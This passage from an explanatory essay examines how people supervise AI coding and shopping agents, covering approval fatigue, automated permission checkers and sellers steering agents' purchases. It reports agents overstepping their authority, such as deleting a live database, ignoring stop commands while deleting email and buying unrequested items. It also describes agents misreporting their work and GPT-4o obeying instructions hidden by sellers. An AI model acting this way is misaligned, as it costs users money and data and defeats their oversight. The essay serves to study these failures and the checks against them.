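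Reviewers may instead have approved more of the agents' code because it got better, which would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They can largely rule out that reviewers became more lenient in general, because approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects between January and June 2025. The drop in comments fits habit somewhat better than justified trust, but better code would also need fewer comments.

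Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when rushed. The study warns that repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. A shopping agent that learns from past approvals could likewise mistake a user's habit of approving express delivery for a preference for it.

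*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two companies that build agents, Perplexity and Anthropic, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests.

There is thus good evidence that people approve frequent requests about routine actions out of habit, but it is less certain how far this extends to purchases. Someone who approves two orders a week has much less chance to form the habit than a programmer who answers dozens of requests in an afternoon, and most people pay some attention to price.

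### How unnoticed departures add up

A simple formula shows how the number of choices and the user's attention combine. Suppose an agent makes *n* choices, each of which departs from the user's wishes with probability *p*, and the user notices any given departure with probability *d*. A single choice then produces an unnoticed departure with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The chance of at least one unnoticed departure in the whole task is

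1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

Let *p* be 1%, so the agent gets 99 out of 100 choices right. The two values of *d* below are the early and late detection rates from Anthropic's test.

| Number of choices | User notices 17% of departures | User notices 5% of departures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 56.5% | 61.5% |

With 10 choices and the early detection rate, the chance of at least one unnoticed departure is about 8%. With 100 choices and the late rate, it is more than 61%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the number of choices. Even if the user stayed as alert as at the start, the chance would be 56.5%, because a user who notices 17% of departures still misses 83%. To keep the risk at 8% over 100 choices, the user would have to notice about 92% of departures.

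The formula assumes that the choices are independent, which is unrealistic. An agent that misunderstands "usual" may make the same mistake with every item on a list. Errors would then cluster in fewer tasks, so a task would be less likely to contain at least one error than the table shows, but the tasks that went wrong would contain more of them. The expected number of unnoticed departures, *np*(1 − *d*), doesn't depend on this assumption as long as the average rates stay the same. It rises more than elevenfold, from 0.083 in the first case to 0.95 in the last.

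The detection rates come from coding and could be too high or too low for shopping. An unfamiliar seller or an unnecessary delivery upgrade is easier to overlook than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. But shoppers are spending their own money and usually know more about what they want than the testers knew about the code. The 1% error rate is invented. The formula also counts a slightly disappointing brand of paper towels the same as a useless plane ticket, so it measures how often errors go unnoticed, not how much harm they do.

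### What the agent knows and the user doesn't

Even an attentive user needs the right information to judge a choice. Before proposing the $122 toner order, a shopping agent may have seen that the usual cartridge is out of stock, that another store has it for $70, or that standard delivery takes three days. If its approval request shows only a product, a seller and a total, the user can't tell whether the order is a sensible compromise. They could search the stores themselves, but then they would be doing the job they gave the agent.

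*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* identifies a new problem with permission screens, in addition to the old ones. The action the user sees may not contain the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example from programming. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge, with some overlap. Uninformative requests probably also encourage automatic approval, since reading them achieves little.

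Giving the user more detail doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed records of an agent's steps. Those who mistook a wrong answer for a correct one often cited the agent's "reasonable" process as justification. A shopping agent's record might show that it compared six sellers and read the reviews, which sounds diligent even if all six sold the wrong cartridge.

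Polished output may reassure people in a similar way. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed almost 10,000 conversations with Claude and found that users checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a small app or a document. The difference was 3.7 percentage points, so any effect is small.

The agent's account can also be wrong, as when Operator understated the cost of Fowler's eggs. In 10.3% of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified on Reddit, the agent misreported what it had done, for example by claiming to have updated a file it had not touched. A user who relies on the agent's summary would have no reason to suspect such an error.

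Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. Those they rated as more serious tended to be ones they expected to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across 23 categories. Several of the serious, hard-to-notice failures involved agents overstepping their authority, such as taking a consequential action without asking. Most of the ratings were reactions to written scenarios. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern.

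The user also has information needed to judge the agent's choices. The toner buyer may know about a spare cartridge in a drawer, and only they know how much they would mind waiting. Good supervision has to combine the user's knowledge with the agent's, and watching the agent work is one way to do this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often left out the brand until they saw the agent's steps going against their preference, then stepped in to clarify. If an agent buys while the user is away, the user can't step in and may discover that they had a preference only when the parcel arrives.

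### Actions that finish before anyone can review them

The timing of a mistake matters as much as whether the user notices it. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could fall under more than one. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead.

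The most common failure was a boundary violation, in which the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Of the 261 boundary violations, which include the egg purchase, 91 were at high autonomy. That number is smaller because there were fewer high-autonomy incidents overall. Boundary violations made up about 38% of incidents at both high and lower autonomy.

By contrast, incidents where someone could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it occurred mostly at high autonomy (54 of 60). They made up 22% of all high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the rest. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

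These counts show what people reported, not how often failures happen. News reports and the public databases that draw on them may favour dramatic cases, and unnoticed failures go unreported. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative size of the counts. The incidents show that some actions leave no time for review, and the contrast between 54 and 6 fits that explanation well. The incidents offer little support for the idea that autonomous agents exceed their instructions more often.

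Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work either. In another incident, a safety researcher at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email in bulk. She sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

A purchase is usually easier to reverse than a database deletion. An agent can pay in seconds, but the seller still has to ship the goods and may accept a cancellation or return, so the toner buyer might have hours or weeks to correct the mistake.

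When nobody can review an action in time, the user depends on whatever system the provider has built around the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that reducing supervision moves the work of verification into that system, which includes permissions, logs, stopping points and means of repair. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see which of these mechanisms a reader could identify.

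| Mechanism | Documents in which it was clearly visible (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check by something sufficiently independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the result | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Records are thus much easier to find than ways to stop or repair an action. Shi and DiFranzo worry that a provider may treat a detailed log as a substitute for accountability. The user then has to check what the agent did after it is too late to intervene. A log of the toner purchase might list every page the agent visited without helping the buyer recover the $34 delivery charge.

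Only one person coded the documents in the audit. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so they are not a representative sample. Refunds and appeals were outside the scope of many of the research papers. Another 40 documents described checkpoints only partially, often mentioning human review but not when it happened. The audit also can't identify controls that companies have but don't describe publicly.

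### Whether experienced users supervise better

The main objection to the argument is that it equates supervision with approving each action, when people may have better ways to supervise. An experienced manager doesn't approve every email an employee sends, and this isn't a failure of oversight if the manager steps in at the right moments.

Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 supports this view. New users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that the rise in automatic approval isn't only due to growing complacency. Users with around 10 sessions' experience stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop), while the most experienced users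 did so in about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experts let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Claude Code also contributes to supervision by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

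This point fits the other evidence. A user who has stopped reading approval requests loses little by switching them off, and might gain if they use the time to watch the work as a whole. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people supervise well when the question is worth their attention.

But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more of the errors that matter, because these figures don't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interruption, and according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17%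 of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Dissanayake and colleagues did count unnoticed errors, with less encouraging results. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from such experience, but it suggests that knowing the subject is more useful for supervision than familiarity with the tool.

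Shoppers often know the subject, at least for things they buy regularly, but they may not have a chance to step in. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many of the users who interrupted it were probably still at the screen. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. A shopper can't try out a cartridge before paying for it, and can't interrupt an agent that reorders supplies overnight while they're away. For unattended purchases, monitoring the agent instead of approving its actions offers little protection unless something brings the user back before the agent pays.

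The objection is stronger when applied to results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Outcomes can improve even as supervision weakens, because the agent makes fewer mistakes. In the formula, if the user notices only 5% of departures, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% still reduces the chance of an unnoticed departure over 100 choices from 61.5% to 9.1%, the same as for 10 choices at the original error rate. More accurate agents can therefore make up for weaker supervision, as long as their error rate falls at least as fast as the number of choices grows.

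## Using a second program to check the first

People tend to stop reading approval requests, so some companies now use a second AI model to check each action the agent proposes and either allow or block it. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a middle ground between asking users to approve every action and having no safeguards.

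The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to the checker. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so its decision doesn't depend on how the agent justifies its actions.

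### Serving a goal and having permission

Nearly everything an agent does serves the user's goal in some way, so auto mode's checker applies the stricter test of whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chooses to do without being asked is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise the agent to fix anything.

Google's Chrome browser applies the looser test. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each step a browsing agent takes, mainly for whether it "serves the user's stated goal". Google's main concern was that hostile web pages would redirect the agent, usually to do something unrelated to that goal. The test is less useful against an agent that goes too far in pursuing the goal.

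The $122 toner order easily passes Google's test because it gets the user some toner. But the agent chose the substitute, the new seller and the overnight delivery itself, so under Anthropic's rule the checker would have to find permission for them in the word "reorder" or the $150 limit. A strict version of this rule would make many shopping agents useless. For example, someone who asks for a birthday present under $40 wants the agent to pick something they haven't named.

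### Two vague requests

An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows why authorisation is hard to judge. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Since the user did ask for branches to be deleted, the checker can't just look for a request to delete. It has to work out which branches the user meant.

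In the other, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorised cancelling one job, but the one the agent picked might have belonged to a colleague.

"The usual toner" leaves the agent the same kind of choice.

### How often the checker is wrong

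Anthropic first tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The checker missed about nine of them (17%), though with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

These rates reflect a choice about which error matters more. Auto mode starts with a quick pass that leans towards blocking. On its own, this pass missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second pass reviews whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more overreaching actions through. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the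 user.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

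Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the checker might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The study used 128 tasks, including job cancellations and branch clean-ups, many of which left it unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. The checkers approved between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% (Codex) of the actions outside the intended scope. They also blocked 10–37% of the permitted actions and were not reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

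These results are much worse than Anthropic's, mostly because the tasks were built to be ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be removed. No checker could have known such a rule, and switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents also never proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the rules stated.

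So a checker is fairly good at enforcing limits the user has stated but poor at guessing ones the user hasn't stated. Yang and colleagues took their rules from the test's answer key, so the rules were complete, unlike most real users' instructions.

Even with complete rules, a checker can miss forbidden actions if it isn't shown what they affect. A command to cancel a job, for example, may contain only an identifying number. When the researchers gave a range of models the rules and used them as checkers, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations. When the researchers also gave them the results of the agent's earlier searches, the models missed 4%. Claude Code's checker isn't shown those results, because they may contain hostile text.

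### From an option to the default

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, including only users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious, unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%). A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a working database, counted as serious. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

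Users chose their own mode, which could affect this result, as could the way the sessions were selected. If Anthropic's safety systems also flagged sessions in which auto mode had already blocked something, those sessions would add harmless cases to the auto mode group and lower its percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined. Still, the result is consistent with its test with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did.

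Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Checking a purchase

Auto mode's standard rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and sending information to outsiders. A command that deletes a database matches one of these rules whatever the user said, but an order for toner looks the same whether or not the user wanted it. A checker for purchases would therefore have to rely mostly on judging consent, and auto mode makes most of its mistakes when judging consent. *RAILS* (2026) points out that even a validly authorised payment to an honest merchant can be for the wrong thing.

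Recognizing danger is a different skill from judging whether an action is permitted. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by keeping an action the same and changing only the evidence about who had allowed it. For example, a refund might be fine while an employee has the authority to issue it, but forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. A filter built to detect unsafe content let through 72 of 80 forbidden actions. Two other models, given the rules and the evidence of permission, judged all 160 cases correctly, though a shopper's request rarely comes with such clear evidence.

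A checker may also approve an unauthorised action because little is at stake. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's checker explicit rules, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. Its stated reason was nearly always that the effects were limited or reversible. A checker would probably approve the purchase of an $88 cartridge for the same reason, since the user can return it.

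The closest work on purchases is *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026). It tested 16 models as shopping agents for clothes and hotel rooms, then added a cheaper second model that read only the shopper's main concern and the product information. If a shopper disliked narrow shoes, for instance, the second model checked whether the description gave positive evidence that the shoe was wide. If it didn't, the agent had to confirm with the shopper before buying.

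This check stopped every purchase an agent would have made on weak evidence, whereas the agents' own reading of the evidence would have stopped only 60%. Under the instruction that gave agents the most freedom, it led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. But the researchers themselves had written the weak evidence into the cases, and they did not test the check on live stores.

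It would probably also approve the $122 toner order, because the product page presumably says that the cartridge fits the printer, and the check considers nothing else. At 81% of the shopper's limit, the price wouldn't have stopped the agents either. Under neutral or permissive instructions, they bought an otherwise suitable item 91–99% of the time whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit, and almost never when it cost 120%.

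To catch such an order, a checker would need to know what this user wants, and people differ a lot. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to play the shopper and say how far the agent could go. Even when the product, evidence, price and return policy were all favourable, 37 of 63 answers did not allow an automatic purchase. A simple statistical model trained on 30–40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 79%. But training on answers about clothes was of little use for predicting answers about hotels in the one person tested for this. Few people would answer 40 questions before reordering toner. A provider could use past approvals instead, though people will have given some of those out of habit.

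Users may still approve a doubtful purchase after a reviewer flags it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. For 44 of them, an automated reviewer decided which actions needed their approval. It flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task and three of the 11 that the task required. Participants approved the seven overreaching actions 46% of the time, with rates of 50% for $12 travel insurance and 39% for a $25 airport lounge pass.

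Some of them may have wanted the insurance, in which case the reviewer worked as intended by giving them the choice. Others may have been less careful than usual because no real money was involved. These purchases were also easier to catch than the toner order, because nobody had asked for insurance or a lounge pass.

A planned test called PayBench comes closer to the toner case. *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money*, Conor Plunkett's funding proposal on Manifund, includes an order for office coffee from "the usual supplier" when another seller is cheaper. Plunkett, who works at a payments company, plans to compare several kinds of control, including a policy check before payment, and to count needless refusals as well as unsafe purchases. Where the right answer depends on unstated preferences, Plunkett would keep a case only if at least seven of ten people agreed on the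 answer. This makes scoring fair, but it would exclude orders like the toner, which some people would welcome and others would refuse.

AI companies have been reluctant to let a checker make the final decision on a purchase. Chrome's agent is supposed to get the user's permission before paying or ask them to complete the payment. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed automatic approval as the default in one version of the company's browser tool but prohibited purchases in every mode.

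### Trusting two systems

A user who can't tell whether an agent stayed within their wishes must also trust a checker, often from the same company. All three products that Yang and colleagues tested paired an agent with a checker from the same developer, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. If the agent and the checker misread "usual" in the same way, the checker adds little. The company may also gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

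Defenders of automated checks reply that the checks should be compared with how people actually review requests. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, but most people don't. The table applies several miss rates to the earlier example of an agent that makes 100 choices and gets 99% of them right.

| Reviewer | Departures missed | Chance of at least one unnoticed departure |
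|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 95% | 61.5% |
| Auto mode, on Anthropic's 52 real cases | 17% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code's checker, on the ambiguous tasks of Yang and colleagues | 54% | 41.8% |
| Codex's checker, on the same tasks | 93% | 60.7% |

The rates come from different tests, and the calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, so it overstates how well a checker built on a similar model would work. Even so, the reply is convincing for long coding sessions. An imperfect checker is much better than a person who has stopped reading, unless the instructions leave out so much that the checker, like the agent, has to guess what the user wants.

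The case for a second program is less convincing for shopping, because people may review purchases better than they review commands. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve all 18 actions themselves refused 60% of those that went beyond the task, while the group with the automated reviewer refused 54%. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the reviewer improved on people's own judgment.

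An automated check is more useful when the agent buys while the user is away, because otherwise nobody would review the order before payment. The check could hold doubtful orders until the user returns, but it will also hold some orders the user wanted. When Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer to one that was already 99% accurate, the second reviewer removed one wrong approval but rejected 171 valid requests.

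A check by the card issuer would at least come from a different company. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company plans to have registered agents send it a record of what the customer intended to buy. In April 2026, American Express was still developing the specification for sharing the cart's contents. Without those contents, an issuer could compare the customer's request only with an amount and a seller's name.

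## How well shopping agents choose for their users

How good an order is for the user depends on how well the agent chooses among the products that meet the user's instructions, because a checker can only allow or block the order the agent proposes. Researchers have studied these choices in mock stores and simulated markets, and Anthropic has studied them in a real market for its employees' belongings.

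An agent can fail its user in several ways that are easy to confuse. It may break a limit the user set, or it may stay within the limit but choose badly, as when it pays $88 for a cartridge that another store sells for $70. A seller may also steer the agent, for example by adding "best seller" to a product page. Steering doesn't always lead to a bad purchase, because the cartridge with that label may also be the best choice for the user.

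### Budgets and simple comparisons

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. In one set of tests, only one product met the user's budget, colour or brand requirement. Each model attempted each task 50 times per product category, with the products reshuffled every time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 exceeded the budget in 4% of trials, while the other six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never did.

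The models made more mistakes when the user stated no priority and one product was simply better than the rest. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in 63.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. Some models' explanations described the higher price as "standard" or the lower one as probably a display error. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Newer models weren't always better, as Claude Sonnet 4 failed this rating test in 28.7% of trials and its predecessor in 6.7%. Most of these mistakes would cost the user little, since a 1% discount on a $62 cartridge is worth 62 cents.

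Agents have more trouble staying within a budget in longer tasks. *TurnFlow* (2026) describes a user who could spend at most $750 on a camera, and only a $679 Canon fit that limit. OpenAI's 5.5 model recommended the Canon. Google DeepMind's 3.1 Pro recommended a Fujifilm from a line that the user had priced at $899, and suggested buying it used or refurbished. That might be useful advice from a friend, but a shopping agent can't make the purchase unless someone is offering the camera within the budget.

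*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 291 tasks that required them to fill baskets within a budget and apply coupons. The best configuration fully succeeded in only 61.2% of the tasks. Agents struggled with requirements that accumulated from item to item and with choosing among coupons that couldn't be combined. *PAUSE* (2026) found that strong models did well on shopping overall but less well on quantities, vouchers and the remaining balance. Not all of these failures break a limit, because an agent that misses the best coupon may still stay within the budget.

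When Du and colleagues tested agents on single products, a coupon budget was among the easiest requirements to meet. Combinations of features, and qualities that agents had to verify in customer reviews, were among the hardest. Agents also have trouble recovering a user's preferences from earlier conversations. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of tasks in *Shopping Companion* (2026), which required this. Most failures occurred because agents checked too little or made other errors in using tools.

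### Position on the page

Most shopping requests have no single right answer, so Allouah and colleagues also measured what influences an agent's choice. They created 500 versions of the store page for each of eight product categories, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They collected between 3,700 and 4,000 choices from each of three models.

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the far left, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle. The researchers estimated that Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without making it less attractive to Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the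 price by 17%.

The row a product appears in has no value to the user, so an agent that pays extra for a product because of its row is choosing badly. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The problem also persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, which suggests that giving agents direct access to a store's catalogue won't remove it.

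Some newer models are less sensitive to the order in which they view products. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two products. When the products had the same price and rating, viewing order shifted GPT-4o's choices by 39.5 percentage points but GPT-5's by only 5.1, a shift that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices still shifted by 47.4 points.

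### Taking the first offer

Shopping agents may also have to deal with sellers' agents, which make offers at different times. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, running each experiment five times. Customers wanted a Mexican meal or a contractor. If an order met every requirement, the customer gained the value of the request minus the price. Otherwise, the customer lost the price.

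When the system supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Showing 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

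The agents' strongest bias was towards the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. This does no harm if the offers are equal, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't check that they are. Sellers may then gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices. A provider could presumably reduce the problem by making its agent collect several offers before it can pay.

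Unlike in the mock store, the leading models showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. This test used only three identical businesses, which may be too few for position to matter much.

### How sellers steer an agent's choice

Sellers control much of what an agent reads about a product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure this influence in money. They showed a model two products that matched on price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and then raised that product's price. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest price increase at which the model chooses that product no more than half the time.

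The researchers ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, varying which product came first and which carried the sentence. The table gives results for headphones. Jev is a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
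| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

If the 12.9% figure applied to toner, GPT-4o would choose a $70 cartridge with the first claim over an identical $62 cartridge without it half the time.

Paying a little more for a popular product can be sensible, because popularity may indicate quality. But GPT-4o also accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over a pair that 1 in 10 buyers returns, even though both descriptions mean the same thing. Llama-3.3-70B accepted no premium for this wording. The premium an agent accepts can also depend on the product. GPT-4o accepted a price almost 20% higher for headphones endorsed by audio experts, but only about 2% higher for a coffee machine with the same endorsement.

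These were artificial choices between two products, with only six pairs in each category. Most of the models are from GPT-4o's generation, so the figures may not hold for the agents people use now.

Cherep and colleagues also tested GPT-5. The sentences they added included a "best seller" claim, an endorsement by the review site Wirecutter and an offer of a second item for free. When the two products differed in price and rating, as products usually do, such a sentence raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13.4 percentage points on average, compared with 30.7 for GPT-4o. When price and rating were equal, the effect on GPT-5 rose to 53.3 points. GPT-5 seems to use sellers' claims mostly to break ties, which does the user less harm.

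Users can also protect themselves by stating preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of endorsements almost disappeared. But when told of one preference, agents tended to let it dominate the decision and largely ignored the product's other qualities. A user who mentions a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest cartridge even if another costs slightly more and has much better ratings.

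Store labels also affect which products agents choose. In the mock store, a "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 8–9%, while "Overall Pick" raised it to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sponsorship may still increase a product's overall chance of selection, because advertisers usually pay for a better position as well.

Sellers can use AI to find out what makes shopping agents choose their products. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use sales data from simulated purchases to rewrite one product's title in each category, mentioning only true features. They ran 200 trials before and 200 after each rewrite. In three-quarters of cases the change had no significant effect, but one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points.

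Some sellers will lie to shopping agents. To test how agents respond, Bansal and colleagues gave businesses invented awards, fake reviews and hidden instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models most likely to take the first offer, so a model that resists manipulation doesn't necessarily compare offers carefully.

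Praise can outweigh a product's obvious shortcomings. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose software tools, not retail goods. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V3 picked the praised but inferior tool in 98% of trials, although that tool was limited to 5 results and the other to 10.

### Bargaining through a weaker model

People who can afford better agents may also get better prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the one run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

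Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals than people represented by Opus. For the same item, Opus sold for an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades, but that skill would also benefit its users.

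Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Tougher instructions couldn't make up for a weaker model, at least in this friendly market among colleagues.

Claude, acting as a shopping agent, bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed by how well Claude had guessed his taste. But few people need two identical snowboards, so the purchase may well have been permitted but unwanted, and asking him first would have prevented it.

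### Whether users notice a poor choice

The employees showed little sign of noticing that Haiku had served them worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

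With only 28 people, Anthropic could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Some participants may also have noticed a difference of two or three dollars and not cared. But unlike ordinary users, they saw the results of all four runs before answering the survey. Someone who had seen only the $38 sale of the bike would have had no reason to suspect that it could sell for $65.

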